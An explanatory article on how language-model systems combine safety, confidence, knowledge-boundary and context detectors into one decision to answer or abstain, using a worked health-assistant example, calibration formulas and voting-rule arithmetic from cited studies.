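# Combining several detectors into one decision to answer or abstain

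## What a detector reports and what an abstention rule decides

An abstention rule decides whether a language-model system sends an answer to the user. The model drafts an answer, one or more detectors each score the request or the draft for one kind of fault, and the rule turns the scores into a single decision to answer or abstain. To abstain is to withhold the answer by refusing, saying "I don't know" or asking the user to clarify. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, also recognises partial abstention, such as a reply that declines to answer and then offers a guess. Some systems reduce such in-between cases to a yes or no by comparing a score with a cut-off.

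A system needs several detectors because answers fail in unrelated ways. No single score covers both harm and falsehood, since a model can be confident in a harmful draft and a harmless draft can be false.

### From four scores to one decision

A detector outputs a pass score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more reason to let the answer through. The rule compares this score with a threshold, and the detector raises a flag if the score is below the threshold.

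Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, describe a system with four detectors of this sort, each with its own base threshold. One monitors the knowledge boundary, which separates the questions a model has the knowledge to answer from those it doesn't. Suppose a user asks a health-information assistant whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure drug that went on sale last month. The table compares invented scores for the draft answer with the paper's actual base thresholds.

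| Detector | What it scores | Pass score | Threshold | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | whether the exchange could do harm | 0.93 | 0.8 | no |
| Confidence | how sure the model is of its draft | 0.74 | 0.7 | no |
| Knowledge boundary | whether the model has the knowledge the question needs | 0.35 | 0.6 | yes |
| Context | whether the draft suits a medical setting | 0.82 | 0.7 | no |

The four scores have produced one flag and three clear results, and a rule must still decide whether the assistant answers. The rule of Sharma and colleagues abstains if any score falls below its threshold, so the assistant withholds this answer. Another rule might compare the plain average of the four scores, 0.71, with a single threshold of 0.7 and pass the same draft.

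Many detectors produce a risk score, which rises with danger and equals 1 minus the pass score. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to a classifier of harmful content, gives the example of a still from a war film. The classifier flagged it for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. As pass scores these would be 0.14 and 0.62. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. One reason is that the classifier can flag a refusal that discusses the harmful content being refused.

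Confusing a confidence score with a risk score reverses the rule, and the mistake is easy to make. Sharma and colleagues build their confidence score partly from perplexity and entropy, which rise as the model becomes less sure of its words. But their rule abstains when the confidence score is low, so anyone who rebuilds the system must reverse the score before comparing it with the threshold. Their fifth detector, for repetition, is explicitly a risk score. The system steps in when a draft resembles an earlier reply too closely, with a default threshold of 0.9.

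### False abstentions and misses

An abstention rule can withhold an answer that the system should have given, which is a false abstention, or pass one that it should have withheld, which is a miss. Both errors can harm people in a health setting. A false abstention could leave a parent with no reply when they ask at night how high a fever is dangerous, and a miss could lead to a patient getting the wrong dose.

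The definitions depend on whether the label "should have answered" applies to the question alone or to the request together with its draft answer. Wen and colleagues label the question, so a wrong answer to an answerable question enters the denominators of both their false abstention rate and their false answering rate. Labeling the request together with its draft is simpler. Under that labeling, the right decision is to abstain whenever the draft is wrong, even if a better model could have answered the question.

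A system can easily score well on a test that measures only one of the two mistakes. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 questions with no supporting evidence, where any answer counts as a hallucination, so a system that abstained on everything would get a perfect score. On 600 prompts from a toxicity benchmark, the strict mode of Sharma and colleagues let no unsafe prompt through (a recall of 1.00), but half of its abstentions were false (a precision of 0.50).

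Moving a threshold involves a trade-off between giving wrong answers and withholding correct ones. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* proves this in general for a rule that withholds an answer when its score falls below a threshold.

According to that 2026 paper, raising the threshold can add to the withheld answers but never remove any, so neither the number of correct abstentions nor the number of good answers lost can fall. A rule of this kind can withhold a wrong answer but cannot replace it with a right one.

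A made-up example with ten draft answers illustrates the trade-off. The confidence detector's pass scores for them, from highest to lowest, are: 0.95 (right), 0.91 (right), 0.88 (right), 0.82 (wrong), 0.77 (right), 0.71 (right), 0.64 (wrong), 0.58 (right), 0.43 (wrong) and 0.31 (wrong).

| Threshold | Answers passed | False abstentions | Misses | Wrong among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 25% |
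| 0.70 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

As the threshold rises down the table, false abstentions never fall and misses never rise. The share of wrong answers among those the rule passes, shown in the last column, goes back up between 0.70 and 0.80 because the rule withholds two more right answers and no more wrong ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) states the condition that excludes this: answers with lower scores must have an expected loss at least as great as answers with higher scores. The scores only need to rank the answers in the right order, even if they don't match real frequencies. In the example, the wrong answer at 0.82 scores higher than three right ones.

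Some wrong answers will pass any moderate confidence threshold. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) took clinical multiple-choice questions, removed the correct option and left "insufficient information" as the right choice. The models seldom chose it. The study counts a wrong answer as unsafe when the model's confidence in it exceeds 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have passed every unsafe answer. LLaMA had the highest rate of unsafe answers, at 0.828.

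### Coverage and error among answered requests

Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers. The other half of the picture is the error rate among answered requests, which the research literature calls selective risk. With $N$ requests, $C$ good answers passed and $E$ misses,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{error rate among answered} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same formulas for right and wrong answers. It notes that a system that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined error rate, because there are no answers to divide by.

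The better the score separates good answers from bad, the less coverage a system loses by lowering its error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this loss for an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of a standard set of small photographs. They used about 5,000 labelled images to find the threshold for each error target and about 5,000 others to check the result. The classifier answered on 96% of the test images with an error target of 5%, on 85% with a target of 2%, and on 79% with a target of 1%. Most of the errors were therefore among the fifth of the images with the lowest confidence scores.

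On hard factual questions, a language model may have to abstain often to make fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models, both now old, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Of all the questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and answered 26% wrongly, while o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and answered 75% wrongly. Among only the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong 54% of the time at 48% coverage, and o4-mini was wrong 76% of the time at 99% coverage. As a share of all questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave two percentage points fewer correct answers and 49 points fewer wrong ones. Because these are different models, the gap reflects more than a difference in willingness to abstain.

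### What to measure, where to draw the line, how to combine

Every abstention rule involves three choices: what the detectors measure, where each threshold is set, and how the rule combines the results. All three affect coverage and error, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another.

Changing the score while holding coverage fixed shows the effect of measurement alone. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) did this with Qwen-7B, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 36.9% when the score was the average log-likelihood of the answer and 27.1% when the model checked its own answer in a second step. The model answered the same number of questions both times, so the gain came from better ranking. The best score can differ between kinds of question. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions,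 the self-check lowered error only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while the summed log-likelihood lowered it to 37.5%.

A model can have an abstention threshold even when nobody has set one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B could abstain when it chose and was not told how confident it had to be to answer. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 39%. A designer who wants more caution can raise the threshold without changing the confidence score. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats the central calibration problem as finding the threshold that lets the system answer as often as possible while keeping error under a set limit.

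A threshold is meaningful only for the score it was set on. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a product with two thresholds, one for whether a response follows from its source and one for whether it addresses the question. The product's two versions can score the same response differently, and AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds when they switch. OpenAI gives a similar warning about upgrades to its moderation model.

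Two systems with the same four detectors can treat the ibuprofen question differently if they combine the results differently. Wen and colleagues leave this step to the system's designer and list "weighted averaging, logical operations, or custom thresholds" as options. The two main rules are the any-detector veto, which abstains as soon as one detector flags a problem, and weighted aggregation, which multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with one threshold.

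### A health assistant with 1,000 questions

To compare combination rules, we need a case where the detectors and their thresholds stay fixed. Health information is a good one because it matters both when a model answers but should abstain and when it abstains but should answer, and models seldom abstain unprompted. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages and found explicit refusals in 0.44% of GPT-4o's replies and 0.06% of GPT-5.4's. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a benchmark of medical multiple-choice questions, giving models an explicit option to abstain led to safer abstention, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little.

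Suppose, then, that a health-information assistant receives 1,000 questions. It should answer 900 of them and abstain on 100. Each of the 100 has exactly one fault, and each fault accounts for 25:

- The request is harmful, for example a plan to obtain opioids with a forged prescription.
- The draft is likely wrong, for example because the model has confused two drugs with similar names.
- The question lies beyond the model's knowledge, like one about a recall announced yesterday.
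- The draft does not suit the setting, like a breezy guess at a diagnosis for someone with chest pain.

Each detector flags 80% of the questions that have its own fault and 5% of all the others, sound questions and other faults alike.

| Questions | Number | Right decision | Safety flags | Confidence flags | Knowledge boundary flags | Context flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 900 | pass | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
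| Harmful | 25 | abstain | 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Likely wrong | 25 | abstain | 5% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Beyond the model's knowledge | 25 | abstain | 5% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Unsuited to the setting | 25 | abstain | 5% | 5% | 5% | 80% |

These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements. Real detectors differ in accuracy, and a real question can have two faults at once. The rates also don't show whether the detectors make their mistakes on the same questions.

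## The four signals and what each one can show

The health assistant's four detectors have the same invented error rates, but real detectors differ in what they examine, how they compute a score and how often they are right.

### Safety

A safety detector estimates whether a request or a draft answer could do harm. A system may need to check both, since a model may safely refuse a harmful request or write a harmful draft in response to an innocent one.

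The simplest detector is a pattern rule. It searches the text for listed words or phrases and gives a pass score of 0 if it finds one and 1 if it doesn't. It is fast and predictable, but a rule with "kill" on its list will flag a question about killing mosquitoes.

A guard model is a language model that developers have trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the formula that turns its verdict into a score. Before the guard writes a verdict, it assigns a raw number, called a logit, to every word it could write next. The calculation keeps only the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" and rescales them to add up to 1:

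$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

With logits of 2.0 for "safe" and 0.5 for "unsafe", the pass score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82.

A guard that learns only to predict this one word can rely on alarming phrases and ignore the rest of the text. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built LLaDA-Guard, which instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them under the label "unsafe" and under the label "safe". The score is the "unsafe" log-likelihood minus the "safe" one. If these are −41 and −43, the difference is 2, which the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-2})$ converts to a risk score of 0.88, giving a pass score of 0.12.

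Some guards return more than a score. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes how Qwen3Guard also gives a category of harm and, for responses, a label showing whether the model refused. The refusal label could help a system avoid blocking a refusal that merely mentions something harmful. Qwen3Guard also has a third verdict, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. On one test set in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 4-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 91.6 in strict mode and 73.8 in loose mode. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the detector flags), here out of 100.

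The best recent guards have average F1 scores between about 80 and 92, depending on the test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its larger model averages 92.1 on harmful requests, compared with 87.0 for the best competing guard. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 83.3 on harmful responses, using a stricter test in which the guard must decide while the answer is still appearing. Both HaloGuard scores come from the guards' developers.

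Such averages can overstate a guard's performance if its developers tune it separately for each test. *HaloGuard 2.0* uses one decision rule for every test, because requests in deployment don't come labeled with the test set they resemble. It estimates that separate thresholds would have added about three points. The Qwen3Guard averages use the score from whichever mode did better on each test.

Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards, including their own, at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The table shows six of them. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so it measures how well a guard ranks texts regardless of the threshold. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that each guard flagged.

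| Guard | Average F1 | Average AUPRC | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 92.7 | 12% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 92.7 | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 94.1 | 20% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 84.1 | 7% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 70.1 | 81.4 | 72% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 35.7 | 71.8 | 2% |

WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard have almost the same F1, but WildGuard raises nearly twice as many false alarms on these prompts. ShieldGemma raises very few, probably because it flags few prompts of any kind at this threshold. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so a guard would flag a smaller percentage of ordinary harmless questions.

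Alarming words are a common cause of false alarms. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?" and reports a false-alarm rate of 4% for its guard on prompts of this kind. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), adding criminal-law terms to neutral questions raised false alarms by 84.2% in a model without task-specific training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a response can also change its safety score, especially with small guards.

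Some apparent false alarms may be errors in the test. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined its own guard's mistakes and judged many of the "safe" labels debatable. That conclusion favors the guard, but people do disagree about what counts as harmful, and this limits how precisely any F1 can measure a safety detector.

Speed also matters when a system runs four detectors on every request. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a guard that writes out its reasoning with a smaller one that scores the text in a single pass. The smaller guard was about 150 times faster and slightly better on responses, with an average F1 of 77.3 against 76.6. On requests it was worse, at 75.9 against 78.7, mainly because of the tests that used images.

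### Confidence

A confidence detector estimates how sure the model is of its draft, as a guide to whether the draft is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) gives formulas for the main methods, all scaled from 0 to 1, where higher means more confident.

One method uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying them would penalise long answers, so the usual score is their geometric mean:

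$$\text{score} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_L\right)^{1/L}$$

Suppose a draft has four tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90. Their product is 0.308, and the fourth root of that is their geometric mean, 0.74, which is the confidence score in the ibuprofen example. The score could instead be the lowest probability, 0.40. With a threshold of 0.7, the draft would pass if scored by the geometric mean but be flagged if scored by the minimum. The difference matters if the doubtful token is the name of a drug or the size of a dose.

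A second method asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and checks whether the answers agree. For short answers, the score can be the share of repeats that match the draft exactly. For longer ones, another model can estimate how likely each repeat is to contradict the draft. Semantic entropy instead groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. With $m$ repeats and a share $P(C)$ of all the answers in group $C$, the confidence score is

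$$1 - \frac{-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)}{\log(m+1)}.$$

Suppose a model is asked how often to take a medicine, and among its draft and four repeats, four answers are "every six hours" and one is "every four hours". The entropy is 0.50. Dividing it by log 5 (1.61) and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score of 0.69. If the draft is one of the four that agree, three of the four repeats match it, so the exact-match score is 0.75. If the draft is the one that differs, the exact-match score is 0, but the entropy score is still 0.69 because the formula treats the draft as another sample. Semantic entropy therefore shows whether the model's answers are consistent, but not whether the draft is typical of them.

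In the third method, self-assessment, the model reads the question and its own answer, then labels the answer incorrect, uncertain or correct. These labels become scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, so thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same decisions. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software toolkit that also offers a five-point scale and a continuous one.

The choice often depends on access and cost. Token probabilities add almost no cost, but many commercial services don't provide them. Repeated sampling works with any model, though each extra answer takes time and money.

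Bouchard and Chauhan tested these methods on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now very old. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, they measured the chance that a right answer from Gemini scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy reached 0.88 and the best self-assessment only 0.51. On open factual questions, keeping only answers with an agreement score of at least 0.6 raised Gemini's accuracy from 28% to 63%.

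No method was best everywhere. For example, the lowest token probability did well on factual questions but poorly on school mathematics. Bouchard and Chauhan note that self-assessment may do better with newer, stronger models or with different instructions. Designers can combine several confidence scores into one, using graded answers to set the weights.

All these scores depend on the model's own behaviour, and none involves checking the draft against outside facts. A model that learned a falsehood in training can give it a high probability, repeat it in every sample and then rate it as correct.

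### Knowledge boundary

A knowledge-boundary detector estimates whether the model has the knowledge to answer a question, and can often do so before the model drafts anything. It needs to catch several kinds of question.

The first signal is whether a question is about events after the model's training data ends. A detector can extract the dates from a question and compare them with the training cut-off. It can easily catch "What did the regulator recall last week?" this way if it knows today's date. "Who is the health minister?" contains no date, but its answer may have changed since training, so the detector would need to estimate how quickly such answers go out of date.

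Questions can also be about people or things that weren't in the model's training data. A detector can extract the names from a question, look them up in a reference database, and give a lower pass score to names that appear rarely or not at all. A lookup alone can't distinguish an obscure real doctor from an invented one, so this method will cause some false abstentions.

Other questions have no definite answer as they stand. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram without saying what the dog weighs. A question may also rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. A classifier or a suitably prompted language model can score the question for each of these problems.

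A different approach is to examine the model's knowledge directly. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider a question under several aspects, such as different disciplines, legal contexts or periods, and estimate how each aspect affects the answer. The method abstains when the effects are inconsistent, because the model's knowledge conflicts, and when they consistently favour abstaining, because the model knows too little.

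AbstentionBench tests how well models recognise these limits without a separate detector. It contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions in 20 data sets, and Kirichenko and colleagues used it to test 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical data set. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample, so small differences between models mean little.

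More capable models were not reliably better at abstaining. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well, and two models with extra training in reasoning had abstention recall 24% lower on average than the models they were built from. These models are old now, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a question but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that such models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it by abstaining. A detector could use this information. But when Kirichenko and colleagues included the written reasoning in their test for abstention, precision fell, because a model can express doubt about a question and still answer it correctly.

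### Context

A context detector estimates whether a draft suits its domain, tone and setting. Domain is the easiest to measure because the detector only has to recognise a topic.

Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, describe one way to do it:

1. Collect 20 questions on the topic and 20 on other subjects, keeping five of each for validation.
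2. Run the questions through the language model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Take the differences between the activations for on-topic and off-topic questions, and find the main direction in which they vary. This direction is the concept vector.
4. For a new question, compute the cosine similarity between its activations and the concept vector. If the similarity is above a threshold, the question is on the topic.

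The study used this detector in one of several techniques for making models abstain on a chosen topic. With most techniques, models abstained on over 80% of questions about the topic itself, but the rate fell by 19% on average for its subtopics. For example, a model that abstained on rivers might still answer a question about the Nile. The fall was 21–26% for prompting and for the technique that used the concept vector, and 7% for one form of fine-tuning. These figures measure the whole process, including whether the model abstained once the detector had recognised the topic, so they don't show how accurate the detector is on its own.

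The context score has to compare the draft with what the setting requires, such as a calm tone, plain words and no diagnosis of chest pain from a single message. Flagging the topic is not enough, because every question to a health assistant may be medical, and a detector that flagged them all would be useless. A language model could judge the draft against a written description of the setting, using a scale like those in the *UQLM* toolkit. The toolkit's own judges rate correctness, so the designer would need to write different instructions and test them on drafts graded for tone. The results of Vasisht and colleagues don't show how accurate such a judge would be.

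### The survey's framework

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen and colleagues, groups the reasons to abstain under the query, the model's knowledge and human values. Its functions for these each take a value from 0 to 1. Answerability, $a(x)$, depends only on the query $x$. Confidence, $c(x,y)$, depends on the query and the draft $y$. Alignment with human values has two functions, $h(x)$ for the query and $h(x,y)$ for the query and draft together.

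A refusal function combines them:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any of } a, c, h \text{ is } 0,\\ 0 & \text{if all of them are } 1,\\ M(a,c,h) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The designer chooses $M$. Higher inputs to $M$ favor answering, but a higher output favors abstaining, so a designer who wants a weighted average of the inputs must subtract that average from 1.

| Signal | Function in the survey | How well it fits |
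|---|---|---|
| Safety | $h(x)$ and $h(x,y)$ | closely |
| Confidence | $c(x,y)$ | closely |
| Knowledge boundary | $a(x)$ or $c(x,y)$ | split between the two |
| Context | mostly $h(x,y)$ | loosely |

The survey splits the knowledge boundary by separating questions that no model could answer from questions that this model can't answer. No one can work out a dog's dose without knowing the dog's weight, so that question lowers $a(x)$. A question about last week's drug recall is answerable, because the recall is in the newspapers, but the model doesn't know the answer. The survey puts this case under the model's knowledge, where the only function is confidence. But a model can be confident about something it has no way of knowing, which is a good reason to give the knowledge boundary its own detector.

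Tone has no function of its own either. It fits best under human values, where the survey includes a response's effect on the user.

### Four hard cases

The signals are easiest to tell apart when a draft has one fault and otherwise looks good. The health assistant might meet these four cases.

**A correct answer to a dangerous request.** A user asks how to obtain opioids with a forged prescription, and the model drafts an accurate answer. The safety detector should flag the draft. The confidence and knowledge-boundary detectors should give it high pass scores, because the answer is within the model's knowledge and the model's confidence in it is high. Accuracy makes this draft more harmful. The safety detector may fail to flag it if the user words the request innocently.

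Suppose a user asks which painkiller the regulator recalled last week. The knowledge-boundary detector should flag the question because it concerns a recent event. The confidence detector may fail to flag it if the model's training data covered an older recall and the model names that drug in every sample. The safety detector should pass the question because it is harmless.

A user asks what dose Dr Odile Farrant recommended in her 1998 trial, and the model answers confidently even though she doesn't exist. A knowledge-boundary detector that checks only dates would miss the problem because 1998 is well before the training cut-off, but one that looks up names should flag it. Token probabilities may be high because the draft is fluent and follows a familiar pattern. Repeated sampling would expose the problem if the model invented a different dose each time, but not if it kept choosing the same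 plausible one.

An answer can be true but too casual for its context. Suppose a patient who has found a lump asks whether it is cancer. The draft correctly says that most lumps are harmless and that a doctor should examine this one, then ends with a joke. The context detector should flag this draft, and the other three have nothing to flag. A context detector that checks only the domain would miss the problem, because a medical answer belongs in a medical setting.

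Each fault needs a different reply, and the wrong one can mislead the user. Wen and colleagues list five ways to word an abstention: saying that the model cannot help, disputing the question, giving several views without preferring one, answering cautiously with a disclaimer, and admitting a lack of knowledge or certainty.

| Case | Detector that should flag | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Forged prescription | safety | decline to help |
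| Last week's recall | knowledge boundary | say that the model's information may be out of date and suggest the regulator's website |
| Invented doctor | knowledge boundary | say that the model has no record of this person |
| Joke about a lump | context | withhold the draft and give the same facts in a suitable tone |

"I don't know" would be untrue as a reply to the first request and might encourage the user to rephrase it. "I'm not sure what dose she recommended" would suggest that Dr Farrant was real. If only the confidence detector flags a draft, the assistant can admit its doubt or ask for a missing detail. The system therefore has to record which detector flagged the draft and, if several did, choose which reason to give.

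### Equal scores and unequal risks

A pass score of 0.8 can mean different things depending on the detector. It might be a geometric mean of token probabilities, a share of matching samples or a guard's probability for the word "safe". One agreement score in Bouchard and Chauhan's collection rescales cosine similarity from a range of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 1, so two texts with a similarity of zero get a score of 0.5.

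Calibration makes scores easier to compare. A calibrated score matches observed frequency, so about 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 turn out well. Suppose two scores are uncalibrated, and 950 of 1,000 drafts with a safety score of 0.8 prove harmless, but only 600 of 1,000 drafts with a confidence score of 0.8 prove correct. The chance of a fault is 5% in the first group and 40% in the second, so a rule that treats the two scores alike would accept eight times the risk in the second group.

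Researchers usually measure this problem with expected calibration error. They sort a detector's verdicts into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. If a guard gives 100 verdicts at 0.95 confidence and 80 are right, the error is 0.15.

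Liu and colleagues found average calibration errors of between 11.4% and 28.5% for nine older guards, mostly because the guards were overconfident. A guard's calibration can vary widely between tests. WildGuard's error was 4.4% on one set of requests and 33.8% on another. A guard can also classify well and still give misleading probabilities. On requests designed to get round a model's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9%. In the newer comparison by Lek and colleagues, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average error, 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard.

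Poor calibration can also make a threshold behave differently when the questions change. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a guard that decided alone when its confidence was high enough and otherwise passed the case to a person or a stronger model. The threshold was set so that the guard decided at least 80% of cases in the development data. At the same threshold, the uncalibrated guard decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three new benchmarks.

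One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number chosen on labelled data. Dividing the earlier logits of 2.0 and 0.5 by 2 lowers the pass score from 0.82 to 0.68. The order of the scores stays the same, but a threshold of 0.8 would now flag the draft it previously passed, so the designer must reset the threshold. Liu and colleagues found temperature scaling more useful for responses and contextual calibration more useful for requests. Contextual calibration corrects a guard's general bias towards one verdict and can work without labelled examples.

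Comparing each score with its own threshold avoids the need to put all the detectors on one scale, but the thresholds may still reflect different aims. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two ways to set a safety classifier's threshold. One maximises recall plus the share of safe texts that the classifier clears. The other chooses the most permissive threshold that still flags every unsafe text in the available data. A flag under the second rule may be much weaker evidence of harm, because a single unusual example can make the threshold very cautious.

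Even perfect calibration would make only the probabilities comparable, not the harm each error could cause. A 20% chance that a draft gives last year's clinic opening hours is a smaller risk than a 20% chance that it gives the wrong dose.

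## The any-detector veto

The any-detector veto compares each pass score only with that detector's own threshold. With $n$ detectors, pass scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the rule is:

$$\text{abstain if } s_i < t_i \text{ for at least one } i; \qquad \text{answer if } s_i \ge t_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Abstaining if any detector flags the draft is the same rule as answering only if every detector clears it. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* gives both forms for Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses. The overall result is a match if at least one filter matches, and "no match" means that the input passed every filter.

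The detector with the smallest margin over its threshold determines the decision. In the ibuprofen example, the margins are 0.13 for safety, 0.04 for confidence, −0.25 for the knowledge boundary and 0.12 for context. The smallest is negative, so the assistant abstains, and would do so even if the other three detectors gave perfect scores.

The two forms give different results if a detector crashes and returns no score. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library treats a detector that fails to run as one that didn't flag, so the system can answer without checking one of the conditions. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

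### One flag, several flags or all of them

The veto is one end of a family of voting rules. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) defines the k-out-of-n rule, which reports a signal if at least $k$ of $n$ sensors detect it. Setting $k = 1$ gives the OR rule, $k = n/2$ a majority rule and $k = n$ the AND rule. The veto is the OR rule if the votes are flags and the AND rule if they are clearances, so the names are easy to mix up.

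The table applies the family to the health assistant, with 900 sound questions and 100 faulty ones. It assumes that the detectors err independently, meaning that one detector's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more or less likely. The last column changes the example so that all 100 faulty questions have the same fault and each of the four detectors flags it 80% of the time.

| Flags needed to abstain | False abstentions, of 900 | Faults caught, of 100 | Caught if all four detectors look for one fault |
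|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the veto) | 167 | 83 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 13 | 12 | 97 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 82 |
| 4 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 41 |

Requiring two flags works badly for the health assistant because only one detector is good at finding each fault. A harmful request, for example, usually raises only the safety flag. In Kallas's model, all the sensors observe the same event, so a second report corroborates the first. With four detectors like that, requiring two flags would be much better than the veto, since it would catch 97 faults instead of nearly 100 but cut false abstentions from 167 to 13. A designer with three safety guards could combine their outputs by vote and give only the result a veto.

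A detector's best threshold also depends on the rule that combines its flag with the others. Rhim and Goyal (2014), in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion*, introduce the problem with a team of physicians choosing between medication and surgery. Their formula for the best threshold uses the fact that a vote matters only when the other votes leave the decision open. If one vote for surgery is enough, a physician's vote matters only when all her colleagues have voted against it, so she should require stronger evidence than if she were deciding alone. If surgery needs a unanimous vote, she should require weaker evidence than if she were deciding alone.

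The same reasoning applies to several guards that check for the same harm. It barely applies to detectors of different faults, because the context detector finding no fault is hardly evidence that a request is harmless.

### How false abstentions add up

Let $f_i$ be the share of sound questions that detector $i$ flags. It clears the remaining $1 - f_i$. If the detectors err independently, the chance that all of them clear a sound question is the product of these shares, and the veto abstains the rest of the time:

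$$F = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i).$$

Kallas gives the same formula for the false-alarm rate of the OR rule. In the health-assistant example, each $f_i$ is 0.05, so $F = 1 - 0.95^4 = 0.185$. The assistant wrongly withholds 18.5% of the 900 good answers, or 167, although each detector flags only 5% of them.

A faulty draft gets through only if the right detector misses it (a 20% chance) and the other three also clear it (a 95% chance each). The veto catches the rest, a fraction of $1 - 0.2 \times 0.95^3 = 0.829$, or about 83 of the 100 faulty drafts. About three of these are caught only because an unrelated detector happened to flag them.

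In all, the assistant abstains 250 times, and 83 of those abstentions (about a third) are correct. Coverage is 75%. The error rate among the answers it gives is 2.3%, compared with 10% if it answered everything.

If total false abstentions are to stay at 5%, each of the four detectors can flag only $1 - 0.95^{1/4}$, or about 1.3%, of the sound questions. Dividing 5% by four gives nearly the same figure. With this limit, each detector also catches fewer faults.

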